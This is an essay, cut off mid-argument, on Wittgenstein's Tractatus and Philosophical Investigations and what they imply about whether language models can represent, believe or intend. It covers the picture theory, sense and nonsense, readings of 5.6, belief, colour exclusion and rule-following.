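# Wittgenstein's limits of language and what a language model can be said to know or intend

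## Background: the picture theory and how a language model works

"The limits of my language mean the limits of my world" is proposition 5.6 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, a short and difficult book on logic, language and the world. Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian philosopher who spent much of his working life in Cambridge. He drafted the book as a soldier in the First World War, and it came out in German in 1921 and in English translation in 1922. Its remarks are numbered so that 5.6 comments on 5 and 5.61 on 5.6, and readers cite them by number. The sentence now also appears in writing about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply.

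A program that has learned only from text looks like a test case for 5.6. But people draw opposite conclusions from Wittgenstein's book. Fei-Fei Li, in *From Words to Worlds* (2025), quotes 5.6 and disagrees with it, at least for machines. Li is a computer scientist whose company builds systems that generate three-dimensional scenes. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and holds that for AI "there is more than just words". Mishra (2025), in *Large Language Models*, opens with the same sentence and describes the models as machines with no stable reference to the real world. By contrast, an essay on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *Anthropic与OpenAI的全部秘密，早已写进1921年的哲学小书里* (2026), treats the *Tractatus* as a blueprint for language models. It relies mainly on 4.26, where Wittgenstein writes that a list of all the true elementary sentences would describe the world completely. The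 essay reads this as a definition of what training on text achieves.

The quotations are part of a dispute about where AI research should go. In January 2026, AI pioneer Yann LeCun launched a company whose website, Quartz reported, said, "Real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times column *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), grants that a computer can't dip its toes in the ocean, but adds that language models "have proven far more grounded than critics expected". Quoting 5.6 can't settle the dispute, because "language" and "world" are technical terms in the *Tractatus*, and 5.6 comes late in a long argument about what it takes for a sentence to be about anything.

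### A sentence as a picture

You can't tell from a list of the guests and chairs at a dinner party how people were seated, since the same guests could have sat in many orders. You also need facts about the seating, such as that Ann sat to the left of Bob and that Bob sat opposite Carla. This is the point of Tractatus 1.1, "The world is the totality of facts, not of things." The smallest possible combinations of objects are states of affairs ("atomic facts" in the 1922 translation), and the world consists of the ones that obtain.

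Each object has a range of possible combinations with other objects. A guest can sit beside another guest but can't be a semitone higher. In Wittgenstein's own examples, a tone must have some pitch, and a speck in the visual field must have some colour (2.0131). To know an object is to know all its possible combinations (2.0123), so if all the objects are given, all the possible states of affairs are given too (2.0124). He calls the whole range of possibilities logical space. Guests only stand in for objects here, because the objects of the *Tractatus* are absolutely simple and Wittgenstein never gives an example of one. He also takes states of affairs to be independent of one another (2.061), so two of them allow four situations: both obtain, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. In general, *n* states of affairs allow 2ⁿ situations.

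Suppose the host lays out a seating plan with name cards. Each card stands for a guest, and the fact that Ann's card lies to the left of Bob's represents that Ann sits to the left of Bob. The cards represent a seating only through their arrangement, so a heap of the same cards represents none. This illustrates Wittgenstein's picture theory (2.13–2.15), which he applies to sentences too. "Ann sits left of Bob" and "Bob sits left of Ann" contain the same words but differ in meaning because the order differs. To make this visible, he suggests imagining a sentence built out of tables, chairs and books (3.1431). The theory also explains how people understand sentences they have never met before, which any account of language has to do. They know the parts and can see how the parts are put together (4.024–4.03).

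The plan can depict the dinner only if the two have something in common. A spatial picture can depict anything spatial, and a coloured picture anything coloured (2.171). Every picture must share logical form with what it depicts (2.18), meaning the possibilities of combination. The cards must be able to lie in the ways the guests can sit, but they needn't look like guests. A gramophone record looks nothing like a score, and neither looks like a symphony, yet a general rule leads from each to the others (4.014–4.0141). On this account, a list of numbers in a computer could be a picture, provided that there is such a rule and that the parts of the list stand for something.

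That second proviso matters a good deal, because the same layout depicts a different dinner if we change which card stands for whom. Wittgenstein compares the links between a picture's elements and things in the world to feelers with which the picture touches reality (2.1515), but he says very little about what makes a name stand for one object and not another.

A picture is true if things are arranged as it represents them, and false otherwise. Nobody can tell from the plan alone whether the guests kept to it; one has to look at the table (2.223–2.224). The 凤凰网 essay uses this remark to explain why chatbots give false answers, arguing that a system which has only encountered pictures has nothing to compare them with. A false plan still represents a possible dinner, and we can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true, since to understand it is "to know what is the case, if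 it is true" (4.024).

### Sense, nonsense, and what a sentence shows

A sentence has sense if it pictures a possible situation, and so is true in some situations and false in others. Two elementary sentences, *p* and *q*, allow four situations, and a compound of the two is defined by which of the four make it true. "*p* and *q*" is true in one of them and "*p* or *q*" in three. There are 2⁴ = 16 such compounds, and Wittgenstein lists them all at 5.101. The tautology, true in all four situations, is at one end of his list, and the contradiction, true in none, is at the other. Someone who knows only that it is raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather (4.461). Wittgenstein calls tautologies and contradictions *sinnlos*, senseless. They picture nothing, but there is nothing wrong with them, and they belong to the symbolism of logic much as 0 belongs to that of arithmetic (4.4611).

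Nonsense (*unsinnig*) is a worse failing. Here the words don't add up to a picture at all, often because nobody has given one of them a meaning in that position (6.53). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2002) offers "Socrates is identical" as a blatant case, and "1 is a number" and "there are objects" as cases that look respectable until one analyses them. Wittgenstein puts metaphysics and ethics under the same heading. By his own admission the sentences of the *Tractatus* belong there too, and he advises the reader to climb up on them like a ladder and then throw the ladder away (6.54). (Anyone who checks the 1922 translation should know that it prints "senseless" for nonsense in several places, 6.54 among them.)

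"There are objects" fails because it is an attempt to state something that language can only show. The seating plan depicts who sits where. Its cards can stand in for guests because cards, like guests, can lie to the left and right of one another, but the plan has this feature without depicting it. Wittgenstein holds more generally that a sentence says that things are arranged in a certain way and shows the logical form it shares with them (4.022, 4.121). "What can be shown cannot be said" (4.1212). For instance, two sentences about Ann show that they are about the same person by sharing a name, though neither states it (4.1211). So the *Tractatus* leaves room for structure that a language has but that nobody can put into words in that language. This is already a problem for a quick use of 5.6 against machines, even before considering the disagreement among scholars over what its "limits"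 are.

Wittgenstein later gave up much of this. After he returned to Cambridge in 1929, he came to think it was a mistake to seek a single account of how all language works. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, he turned from what sentences depict to what people do with them. He used the term "language-games" for shared activities that involve language, such as giving and obeying orders, and "form of life" for the shared human ways of acting that underlie them. On this view, a word's meaning is, in most cases, how people use it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, summarizes the change as the view that an utterance counts as a move only within publicly shared ways of going on.

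### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), shows how a common scheme splits "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: two for "Leiden", one for each of the other four words and one for the full stop. Using pieces of words is a compromise, because a vocabulary of whole words would be huge and still miss rare ones, while single letters would make every text very long.

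The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" gets one set of numbers in a text about money and another in a text about a river. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every text, unlike the parameters, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model uses the final activations to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

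The first and longest stage of training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives high probability to text that people have actually written. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and this sum is the training objective:

Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | token₁, …, tokenₜ₋₁)

Suppose the training text runs "Ann poured until the tea ran over. The cup is full." After the second "The", the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.2, then "is" 0.5, then "full" 0.1. In natural logarithms, these three tokens contribute −1.61 − 0.69 − 2.30 = −4.60 to the sum. If a small change to the parameters raises the probability of "full" to 0.4, the contribution rises to −3.22, and training moves the parameters in that direction. The highest possible sum is 0, which would require a probability of 1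 on every token. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each step is the token that comes next.

Developers then train the model further. In one kind of training, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the parameters to make the preferred sort more likely. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that this stage mostly adjusts the output and leaves the model's internal representation of language largely unchanged, though he notes that others disagree. Another kind uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, which may not resemble any human text. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that recognising a good output is usually easier than producing one for the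 model to copy. They call this method, reinforcement learning, the basis of modern reasoning models.

The models of 2026 process more than words. Van Duijn and colleagues stretch the term "large language model" to cover systems that process computer code, images and commands to other software. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, carries out the commands (such as running a program or opening a web page) and feeds the results back to the model as input. Some models also learn from recorded sequences of robot actions. These developments make a common complaint out of date. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority (CNIL), repeats the charge that language models "operate within symbols, not within space and time", then notes that models able to interpret images as well as text reached the market in 2024. An image file is also a string of symbols,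 but it comes from a camera pointed at something, and most sentences are not recorded from the world in this way.

### What "token prediction" leaves open

A language model is trained at first to predict the next token, and the finished system still produces its answers one token at a time. But the common description of a language model as only predicting the next token fits very different machines. The simplest language models were tables of counts. A bigram model, for example, estimates the chance that "full" follows "is" by counting how often the pair occurs in a body of text and dividing by the number of times "is" occurs. This calculation is fully understood, and it uses only word counts, not information about the things the words refer to.

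A modern network can't be a table like that. Schüle explains why counting fails: a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences. No collection of texts could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, so the network has to generalise somehow. Some predictions also involve performing another task. In one of Schüle's examples, the text asks for the French for "sea otter", and predicting the right continuation, "loutre de mer", means translating the phrase.

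None of this settles how the network predicts the next word. In the story about Ann, it might give "full" a high probability because that word tends to follow "cup is" in passages that mention pouring. Or some of its activations might stand for the cup and others for how much is in it, and change as the story changes. If both methods produce the same probabilities, the training objective gives them the same score, so we need experiments on a particular model to find out which one it uses.

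A system can represent something without knowing or intending it. The seating plan represents Ann as sitting to the left of Bob, and if that is where she sits, it represents her truly. The host knows where Ann is and intends her to sit there, but the plan does neither. A language model is far more complicated than a set of cards, and it produces new arrangements without a host to lay them out. Whether it can correctly be said to represent, know or intend anything depends on what one requires: that it can put the matter into words, that its inner states have the right structure, or that what it does has the right place in a practice people share.

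## What "the limits of my language" can mean, and the test each reading gives

To use 5.6 as a test of machines, we have to know what would count as outside the limit. Readers of the *Tractatus* disagree about this. The best evidence is the short remarks from 5.6 to 5.641, which are mostly about logic and the self.

### A limit set by vocabulary

Most people who quote 5.6 take it to mean that if I have no words for something, I can't think about it. Under the verbal test, which is based on this reading, a system represents only what it can put into words. If a model could never tell us where Ann was sitting, however we asked, then by this test it would not represent where she was sitting, whatever its activations were like.

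The word "my" supports this reading, and so, at first sight, does 5.62, where Wittgenstein explains that he means the language I understand. But we can look at a limit of vocabulary from both sides. Parents can say that their child has no word for mortgages, and in a few years the child will have one. At 5.61 Wittgenstein denies that anyone could do this with the limit he has in mind. We can't say that the world contains this but not that, because logic would then have to view the limits "from the other side also". In the preface he writes that what lies beyond the limit is "simply nonsense", not thoughts that someone with more words could have.

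*On Saying and Showing* describes a limited language in which every sentence has the form "X is at (i, j)" and places something on a grid covering the earth's surface. Its speakers can say that a ship is at (3, 7). They can't say where (3, 7) is, although nobody could fully understand the language without being able to find some point on the grid. English speakers can easily say where it is. The example is partly a contrast, because what Wittgenstein calls unsayable is unsayable in any possible language. A chatbot that lacked the words for some smell or dance step would be limited only in the way the grid speakers are.

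A second popular use of 5.6 runs the other way. Mishra reports a column in which David Brooks quotes it for the idea that language never conveys the fullest understanding of life. Mishra agrees, and compares Wittgenstein's point to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But if life outruns language, the two limits lie in different places, and 5.6 puts them in the same place. Wittgenstein does speak of something inexpressible near the end of the book (6.522), though not as a stock of truths, since for him a sentence can express whatever is true or false. (The comparison with Gödel doesn't work either. His theorem concerns sentences that a formal system can express but can't prove.)

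So there is little reason to attribute the verbal test to Wittgenstein. It might still be correct, but that would need its own evidence, and a single system that carries and uses information it can't report would refute the test.

### Solipsism and the eye

Wittgenstein's own comment on 5.6 is about solipsism, the view that only I and my experience exist. He writes that what the solipsist means "is quite correct, only it cannot be said" (5.62). Some of Wittgenstein's wording comes from Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who held that the whole known world is "only object in relation to the subject". The commentator P. M. S. Hacker conjectured that Wittgenstein reread Schopenhauer while writing the last of his surviving wartime notebooks. Pears, in *Wittgenstein's Treatment of Solipsism in the Tractatus*, finds this plausible. Hacker also sees a link to a solipsism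 built on private experiences, but Pears disagrees because Wittgenstein never commits himself to the view that his objects are experiences.

Pears thinks the main target was a theory that Bertrand Russell, Wittgenstein's teacher at Cambridge, held in 1913. Russell accepted that we never encounter our own self in experience, and concluded that we know it only by description, as whatever is attending to *this*, where "this" is some present experience. Pears points out that we can then pick out the self only through the things it experiences. If a solipsist says that nothing exists except what is present to me, and "me" just means "whatever these things are present to", the claim rules nothing out. Wittgenstein later compared his own solipsist statement to building a clock and then fastening the dial to the pointer, so that the two go round together.

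In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein compares the self to an eye. You don't see your own eye, and nothing in your visual field lets you infer that an eye sees it (5.633). The self of solipsism shrinks to a point, leaving only the world, and solipsism "coincides with pure realism" (5.64).

Proposition 5.64 leads away from an idealist reading of 5.6, and Pears calls the theory of representation behind it "essentially realist". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), which connects language models with the theory that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inferences, takes the idealist reading. It describes the *Tractatus* as equating the limits of language with those of the world, and adds in brackets that Wittgenstein's conception of the world is idealistic. If that were right, one might say that a model trained on text has a world made of text.

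The solipsist reading gives us no test. To apply one, we would have to find the subject whose world it is, and Wittgenstein holds that there is no such subject to find in a machine or a person. Pears draws one consequence that bears on machines. If no self has a special place, there is "no privileged set of picturing facts". The world contains the facts that make up my thoughts, yours, and an elephant's if it has any, so this argument does not limit picturing to human beings.

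### The limit of any possible language

On the logical reading, the limit in 5.6 is the limit of what anyone could say in any language. *Solipsism and the Graspability of Fact* contrasts this with the sentences of a particular language, such as English or Japanese. It also warns against reading Wittgenstein as comparing the thinkable with the possible and finding that they happen to coincide. To make that comparison, we would have to describe combinations of objects first and then ask whether they were possible. The paper's analogy is a rook that moves diagonally in chess. Somebody can push the piece of wood that way, but a rook is a piece that moves along ranks and files, so there is no such thing as a rook's diagonal move.

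The word "my" is the hard part for this reading. In Wittgenstein's gloss at 5.62, "der Sprache, die allein ich verstehe", the word "allein" normally goes with the word before it, which makes the fuller phrase "the only language I understand". Some readers instead took him to mean a private language that only I understand. Jaakko Hintikka, who read it the first way, also explained "my". Schang's *Wittgenstein's Attitudes* quotes him as arguing that Wittgenstein cares only about what is *necessarily* mine, and that the only necessity in the *Tractatus* is "the empty tautological necessity of logic". The limits of my language are then "nothing but the limitations of language in general" (Hintikka, quoted in Murphy 2025).

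*Solipsism and the Graspability of Fact* reports that Wittgenstein added 5.61 late. In the notebooks and an earlier draft, the precursor of 5.6 led straight to that of 5.62, so we can't simply read 5.6 as a special case of 5.61, the impersonal remark that now follows it. The paper adds that if "I" were one thinker among many, 5.62 would mean that the world belongs to Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Still, the logical reading makes the best sense of 5.61 and 5.64. On that reading, the limit is the same for every possible language, so 5.6 can't separate a person from a chatbot. Everything that a picture can represent lies inside the limit. Under the structural test, which comes from this account, a system represents a situation if parts of its state stand for the situation's parts and combine in the same way.

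### A book with no theory in it

Conant and Diamond (2004), in *On Reading the Tractatus Resolutely*, would object that the *Tractatus* offers no account to borrow. They take Wittgenstein at his word when he writes at 6.54 that whoever understands him will recognise his sentences as nonsense. A "resolute" reader, in their sense, denies that these sentences convey insights too deep for words, and that we need a theory of meaning from the book to see that they are nonsense.

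Some readers think the *Tractatus* contains a theory of which sentences make sense, and that its own sentences make none by that theory. Conant and Diamond argue that these readers face a dilemma. Either "nonsense" has a weak meaning here, and we can understand the sentences after all, or it has its usual meaning, and we have no intelligible theory and no grounds for calling anything else nonsense. Conant and Diamond also describe how someone might go wrong by imagining the limits of thought as the border of a territory, with an inside and an outside. Talk of machines trapped inside language depends on this image.

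The opposing case rests on details of the text. *Resolutely Reading the Tractatus* cites 4.1272, where Wittgenstein writes that we get nonsense whenever we use "object" as an ordinary concept word, as in "There are objects". Resolute readers hold that a sentence is nonsense only because someone has failed to give one of its signs a meaning. On that view, we could easily fix "There are objects" by giving "object" a harmless meaning, but 4.1272 doesn't seem to allow for that. The essay finds the resolute reading implausible, but credits it with correcting how people understand "nonsense".

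If Conant and Diamond are right, the book yields no test, only the habit of asking people what they mean by words like "world" and "limit". The structural test could still be useful even if Wittgenstein wanted readers to discard the idea behind it, but it would have to be defended as a hypothesis about representation, without appeal to his authority.

### Three lights

Suppose that a house has a kitchen light, a hall light and a cellar light, each with its own switch. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the sentences "The kitchen light is on", "The hall light is on" and "The cellar light is on". They aren't elementary, because a light isn't simple, but they are independent of one another, as Wittgenstein required elementary sentences to be before he dropped the requirement. There are 2³ = 8 possible worlds: one with no lights on, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. A compound sentence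 can be true or false in each of these worlds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different compounds, or truth-functions. "Exactly one light is on" is true in three worlds. "The kitchen light is on or the hall light is off" is true in six.

Ten lights already give 1,024 worlds and 2¹⁰²⁴ truth-functions, a 309-digit total that is too many for any system to store. But a system needs only ten on-off elements to picture any one of those worlds, and with rules for "not" and "and" it could build any truth-function it needed.

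A panel of three small bulbs is enough to picture the world in which the kitchen and cellar lights are on and the hall light is off. Each bulb stands for a light and, like the light, can be on or off. At the moment the kitchen and cellar bulbs are on and the hall bulb is off. A dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, could also represent this world by pointing to 5. The dial has one position for each world, so it tells the worlds apart as well as the panel does, but no part of it stands for the hall light. Wittgenstein requires a sentence to have exactly as many distinguishable parts as the situation it represents (4.04), and the dial seems to fail this requirement. If the owner puts in a fourth light, the panel needs one more bulb, while the dial needs eight more positions. We can also change what the panel represents about the hall, and nothing else, by changing one bulb.

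But 5 in binary is 101, so if we read the dial's positions in binary, we find a digit for each light (on, off, on). Wittgenstein lets any general rule connect a picture with what it depicts, as with the gramophone record and the score, so he can't easily exclude this one. With enough ingenuity, we could read almost any structure into almost anything. So the structural test also needs to require that the system itself uses the parts separately. If the dial drives a machine that switches on the hall light whenever the middle digit is 0, the digit is no longer just our way of reading the dial.

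A list of true sentences would do instead only if we knew it was complete. Suppose a file contains "The kitchen light is on" and "The cellar light is on", and both are true. We can't tell from the file whether the hall light is off or the writer forgot about it. At 4.26 Wittgenstein says that *all* the true elementary sentences describe the world completely, and that so do all the elementary sentences together with which are true and which are false. A collection of text isn't guaranteed to contain every true elementary sentence, or to contain every elementary sentence and show whether it is true or false.

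A program might also store the two sentences whole, as item 1 and item 2. It would then have two labels with no part in common, and it could not form the missing sentence about the hall. Wittgenstein writes, "Only facts can express a sense, a class of names cannot" (3.142).

The names also have to stand for something. If we swap "kitchen" and "cellar" throughout the file, we get the same two sentences, so the list doesn't determine which name belongs to which light. Wittgenstein does hold that we could describe the world completely in general terms, without first attaching names to objects (5.526). For this house, such a description would be "Two lights are on and one is off", which is true in three of the eight worlds.

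### Probability, false answers and the return of the picture theory

We can use the example to check some recent claims about the *Tractatus* and AI. The 凤凰网 essay cites 5.15, where Wittgenstein defines the probability that one sentence gives to another. It claims that replacing "sentence" with "token" gives the mathematical definition of next-token prediction.

On this definition, the probability that one sentence gives another is the share of the worlds where the first is true in which the second is true too. "The kitchen light or the cellar light is on" is true in six worlds, and the kitchen light is on in four of those, so it gives *p* a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. The cellar light is on in two of the four worlds where the kitchen light is on, so *p* gives *r* a probability of 1/2. If we add *q*, two worlds remain and *r* is true in one of them, so the probability is still 1/2. However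 many elementary truths we learn, the next one stays at 1/2, and Wittgenstein accepts this (5.152). A model that assigned probabilities in this way would learn nothing from a billion documents in which kitchen and cellar lights go on together. Training on text rewards a model for picking up such regularities.

The same essay identifies logical space with the space in which a model represents words as lists of numbers. It relies on a Chinese translation of 2.0131, "A point in space is an argument place", which renders "argument place" as 论证位置, suggesting a place in a piece of reasoning. But Wittgenstein means a slot in a function, like the *x* in *f*(*x*).

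*Language, Logic and the Future of AI*, a forum post, makes a different and more tempting mistake when it claims that hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods of language models, are meaningless because they correspond to no conceivable state of affairs. If a chatbot cites a court case that never took place, we can look for the case, fail to find it and conclude that the chatbot was wrong. We couldn't do that if its answer had no sense. Wittgenstein says that a sentence mentioning a complex thing that doesn't exist is "not nonsense but simply false" (3.24). The post itself says that meaning depends on whether we can test a sentence, not on whether it is true, and by that standard most hallucinations have a meaning.

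The post also proposes that developers of safety-critical systems filter their training text, for example by removing or flagging ethical and religious sentences, because these picture nothing. Such a filter is unlikely to work by inspecting the wording. Wittgenstein writes that to see what a sign symbolises, we have to consider how people use it (3.326).

Lavelle has a better case in *Back to the Tractatus*, where he argues that language models make the picture theory relevant again. He begins with a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and came to represent the board internally, but he finds this case too limited to be fully convincing, because any list of moves fixes a single position on the board. He relies more on a language model that had learned from text but could caption images once a separate vision model had turned them into sequences it could take as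 input. Othello is the better evidence for meeting the structural test, which requires parts of a system's state to stand for parts of a situation, such as squares and counters. A good caption doesn't show which parts of the model's state, if any, stand for things in the image, such as a dog and a ball.

Lavelle adds, as a nuance, that a word's meaning lies in its usage patterns across the whole language rather than in the structure of single sentences. But in the *Tractatus*, the structure of the single sentence is what makes it a picture. Lavelle may have confused the question of how a network comes to have parts that stand for things with the question of what makes an arrangement of those parts a representation. Patterns of usage may well answer the first. He also thinks that the theory struggles with sentences like "I felt sorry for him", because "felt" and "sorry" are hard to map to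 concrete images. But a picture in Wittgenstein's sense needn't look like anything, and Wittgenstein considered everyday sentences to be in perfect logical order as they stand (5.5563).

### "A believes that p"

Even if a model pictures the kitchen light as being on, we may still wonder whether it believes that the light is on. The *Tractatus* gives an account of belief at 5.54 to 5.5422, which addresses an apparent exception to Wittgenstein's view that one sentence can occur inside another only as material for truth-functions. "The kitchen light is on and the hall light is off" fits this view because its truth depends on whether its parts are true, but "Ann believes that the kitchen light is on" doesn't seem to fit, since it may be true whether the light is on or off.

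In 1913 Wittgenstein attacked Russell's view that belief is a relation between a mind and the various things the belief is about. *The theory of judgment*, a University of Cambridge lecture handout, reprints letters in which Russell admits that he couldn't understand the objection but felt "in my bones that he must be right". Part of the objection survives at 5.5422, where Wittgenstein writes that a correct account of judgment must show that nobody can judge a nonsense. If belief only relates Ann to a collection of items, nothing prevents her from judging that "this table penholders the book", an example from Wittgenstein's early notes.

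Wittgenstein proposes that "A believes that *p*" has the form "'*p*' says *p*" (5.542). One fact represents another because the elements of the first stand for the objects in the second. Lokhorst (1988), in *Ontology, Semantics, and Philosophy of Mind in Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, makes this exact by treating the name "A" as short for the class of facts that make up the person at the time. On this reading, "A thinks that *p*" is true if and only if at least one of these facts is a picture that says that *p*.

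Nothing in this condition mentions a self that has the thought. Wittgenstein concludes at 5.5421 that there is no such thing as the soul of "superficial psychology", and that a composite soul would not be a soul. Lokhorst's *Wittgenstein on the Structure of the Soul* (1991) lists four conflicting interpretations of this remark and adds a fifth, that the soul doesn't represent anything, because whatever represents a fact must be complex and a soul would have to be simple. Lokhorst considers the remark false, or at best misleading. Some commentators reply that a metaphysical subject is still needed to give the pictures their meaning, but Lokhorst finds it incomprehensible how something outside the world could do that.

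On Lokhorst's interpretation, the *Tractatus* doesn't support the argument that a language model can't believe anything because it has no self. If a model's activations include an arrangement that represents the kitchen light as being on, the model meets the condition for belief just as Ann does, and her meeting it doesn't depend on a self either.

Unfortunately, many things meet the condition. A notebook with "The kitchen light is on" written in it does. A model processing a story in which Ann wrongly thinks that the hall light is on may need one picture of the light as on, for Ann's belief, and another of the light as off. By Lokhorst's condition, the model then thinks both that the light is on and that it is off. Lokhorst acknowledges that the condition demands little. Any other attitude can take the place of thinking, and his symbol stands for the "most general" one. So we can learn from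 5.542 at most that A has the thought that *p* in some way. A may believe it, doubt it, hope for it or attribute it to somebody else.

David Favrholdt, whom Schang quotes, offers a way to exclude the notebook. On his view, marks become a proposition only when someone thinks them. There is support for this at 3.11, where Wittgenstein calls thinking the sense of a sentence its "method of projection". But then we need to know what thinking is before we can apply the account to a model, and we had hoped the account would tell us. Favrholdt also equates thinking *p* with asserting it, which leaves no room for merely supposing that *p*. Wittgenstein seems not to have minded. He dismissed Frege and Russell's assertion sign as logically meaningless because it shows only that they hold a sentence true (4.442).

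Another odd result of the account is that anyone who believes a sentence also believes every other sentence that is true in the same worlds, because they all have the same sense. With three lights there are only 256 things to believe, however they are phrased. But a person may agree that the kitchen and hall lights aren't both off, yet hesitate over a longer sentence that is true in the same six worlds. A model may likewise answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. On Lokhorst's condition, the wording can't affect whether the person or the model has the belief.

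If Ann believes the hall light is on, she will tell a guest who asks, switch it off before she goes to bed, and change her mind if she finds the hall dark. If she is only supposing it, she needn't do any of this. The picture of the light as on may be the same in both cases, so we can't tell belief from supposition by examining the picture, in Ann or in a model.

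## What the later Wittgenstein says about meaning, knowing and intending

The difference between Ann believing that the hall light is on and merely supposing it lies in what she goes on to do. In his later work, Wittgenstein looked for most such differences in what people do and the circumstances in which they do it. One of the first parts of the *Tractatus* he gave up was the claim that elementary sentences are independent of one another. That independence is why three lights, each either on or off, give eight possible worlds.

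### Red and green

Colours aren't independent of each other in the way that the hall light can be on whatever the other lights are doing. If a point in the visual field is red, it isn't green, and at 6.3751 Wittgenstein calls it "logically impossible" for two colours to be in one place. Yet he says in the same remark that two elementary sentences can't contradict each other. Cuter's *Tractatus 6.3751* lists three ways out: denying that the exclusion is logical, giving up the independence of elementary sentences, or denying that "This point is red" is elementary. Wittgenstein takes the last in the *Tractatus*, so he still had to show how colour sentences break down into simpler ones that reveal the contradiction.

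In 1929 he explained why he couldn't provide it. Wittgenstein's *Some Remarks on Logical Form* considers a patch with two units of brightness. We can't analyse "The patch has two units" as "The patch has one unit, and the patch has one unit", because repeating a sentence adds nothing, so this only means that the patch has one unit. Nor can we treat the two units as different things, *b*′ and *b*″, because we could then ask which of them a patch with a single unit has, and that question is absurd.

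He concluded that statements of degree can't be analysed further and that elementary sentences can exclude one another. He compares a place in the visual field to a chair with room for only one person, so "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" can't both be true. Likewise, the truth table for "red here now" and "blue here now" omits the row in which both are true, leaving three rows instead of four. With ten colours for a single point there are eleven possibilities, one for each colour and one for none of them, compared with 1,024 for ten independent lights.

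So although a panel of bulbs seemed a better picture than a dial for the three lights, the dial is better for a point with ten possible colours. Its pointer can't be in two positions at once, whereas a row of ten bulbs could show red and blue together. We have to look at how colour words, or temperature words, work together to find out which combinations to allow, because we can't work this out from the rules for "not" and "and".

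Wittgenstein never gave the paper. According to an editor's note to the Polish translation, *Kilka uwag o formie logicznej* (1997), he spoke to the meeting about generality and infinity in mathematics instead, and later called the text worthless. Scholars dispute how much the colour problem contributed to his change of mind. He credited two Cambridge critics, Frank Ramsey and the economist Piero Sraffa, with helping him recognise his "grave mistakes".

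### Builders and tools

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) begins with Augustine's account of how he learned to talk by watching his elders name things. Wittgenstein finds in it the idea that every word has a meaning, and that this meaning is the object the word stands for. He then invents a language that fits the idea (§2). A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks us to imagine that these four words are the whole language.

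The builder's assistant may have learned "slab" from a teacher who pointed to slabs, and he may picture a slab whenever he hears the word, but neither is enough for understanding. If the teacher had pointed to the same slabs but trained him to keep clear of whatever the builder named, he would have understood the word differently (§6). Wittgenstein compares this to a lever, which is a brake lever only together with the rest of the mechanism. Actions belong to the language-game as much as words do (§7), so a written record of the builder's calls would be incomplete without the stones and the fetching.

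He then adds some words to the language (§8). The builder says "d, slab, there", shows a colour sample and points. The assistant recites the letters from "a" to "d" and takes one slab of that colour for each letter. Saying that "d" stands for a number as "slab" stands for a kind of stone doesn't make their uses any more alike (§10). The uses of words are as varied as those of the tools in a toolbox (§11).

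The picture theory still has a place in this scheme. At §48 Wittgenstein describes a game in which "RRBGGGRWW" stands for a three-by-three square of red, black, green and white squares. The letters stand for squares and their order stands for the arrangement, much as the *Tractatus* required. But he no longer thinks the situation has absolutely simple parts. If someone asks whether the figure has nine elements or only four, one for each colour, he replies that it doesn't matter as long as we avoid misunderstandings. In the *Tractatus* he said almost nothing about what links a name to a thing, but here he describes how people make the link. "R" names red squares because, for instance, people learned to use it that way, or because they settle disputes with a table that pairs letters with colours (§53). So a system could pass the structural test in this game, but the parts of its sentences would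 get their meaning from what people do with them.

The slogan "meaning is use" comes from §43, where Wittgenstein makes a more cautious claim. He says that for many uses of the word "meaning", "though not for all", "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He doesn't list the exceptions, and he adds that people sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer. In G. E. M. Anscombe's translation, we can *define* the word "meaning" this way. The 2009 revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, uses the weaker word *explain*. One argument for the remark is that a name keeps its meaning after its bearer dies, since otherwise we couldn't say that Mr N. N. is dead (§40).

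### The pupil who writes 1004

If a word's meaning is its use, it is hard to see how anyone can grasp that meaning in a moment, since the use extends to cases nobody has met yet. Wittgenstein's main example is a pupil who has learned to write number series (§185). Given the order "+2", he writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and his teacher has tested him up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way.

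The teacher will say that he meant 1002 to follow 1000. But he wasn't thinking of that step when he gave the order, or of the step from 1866 to 1868, and there are infinitely many more (§186). Wittgenstein allows that the teacher did mean it, in the sense that he would have said "1002" if someone had asked. He compares this to saying that one would have jumped into the water then if somebody had fallen in (§187). A fuller statement of the rule wouldn't determine the next step, because the pupil could interpret that in his own way too. It then seems that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule" (§201), in which case nothing the pupil writes could be right or wrong.

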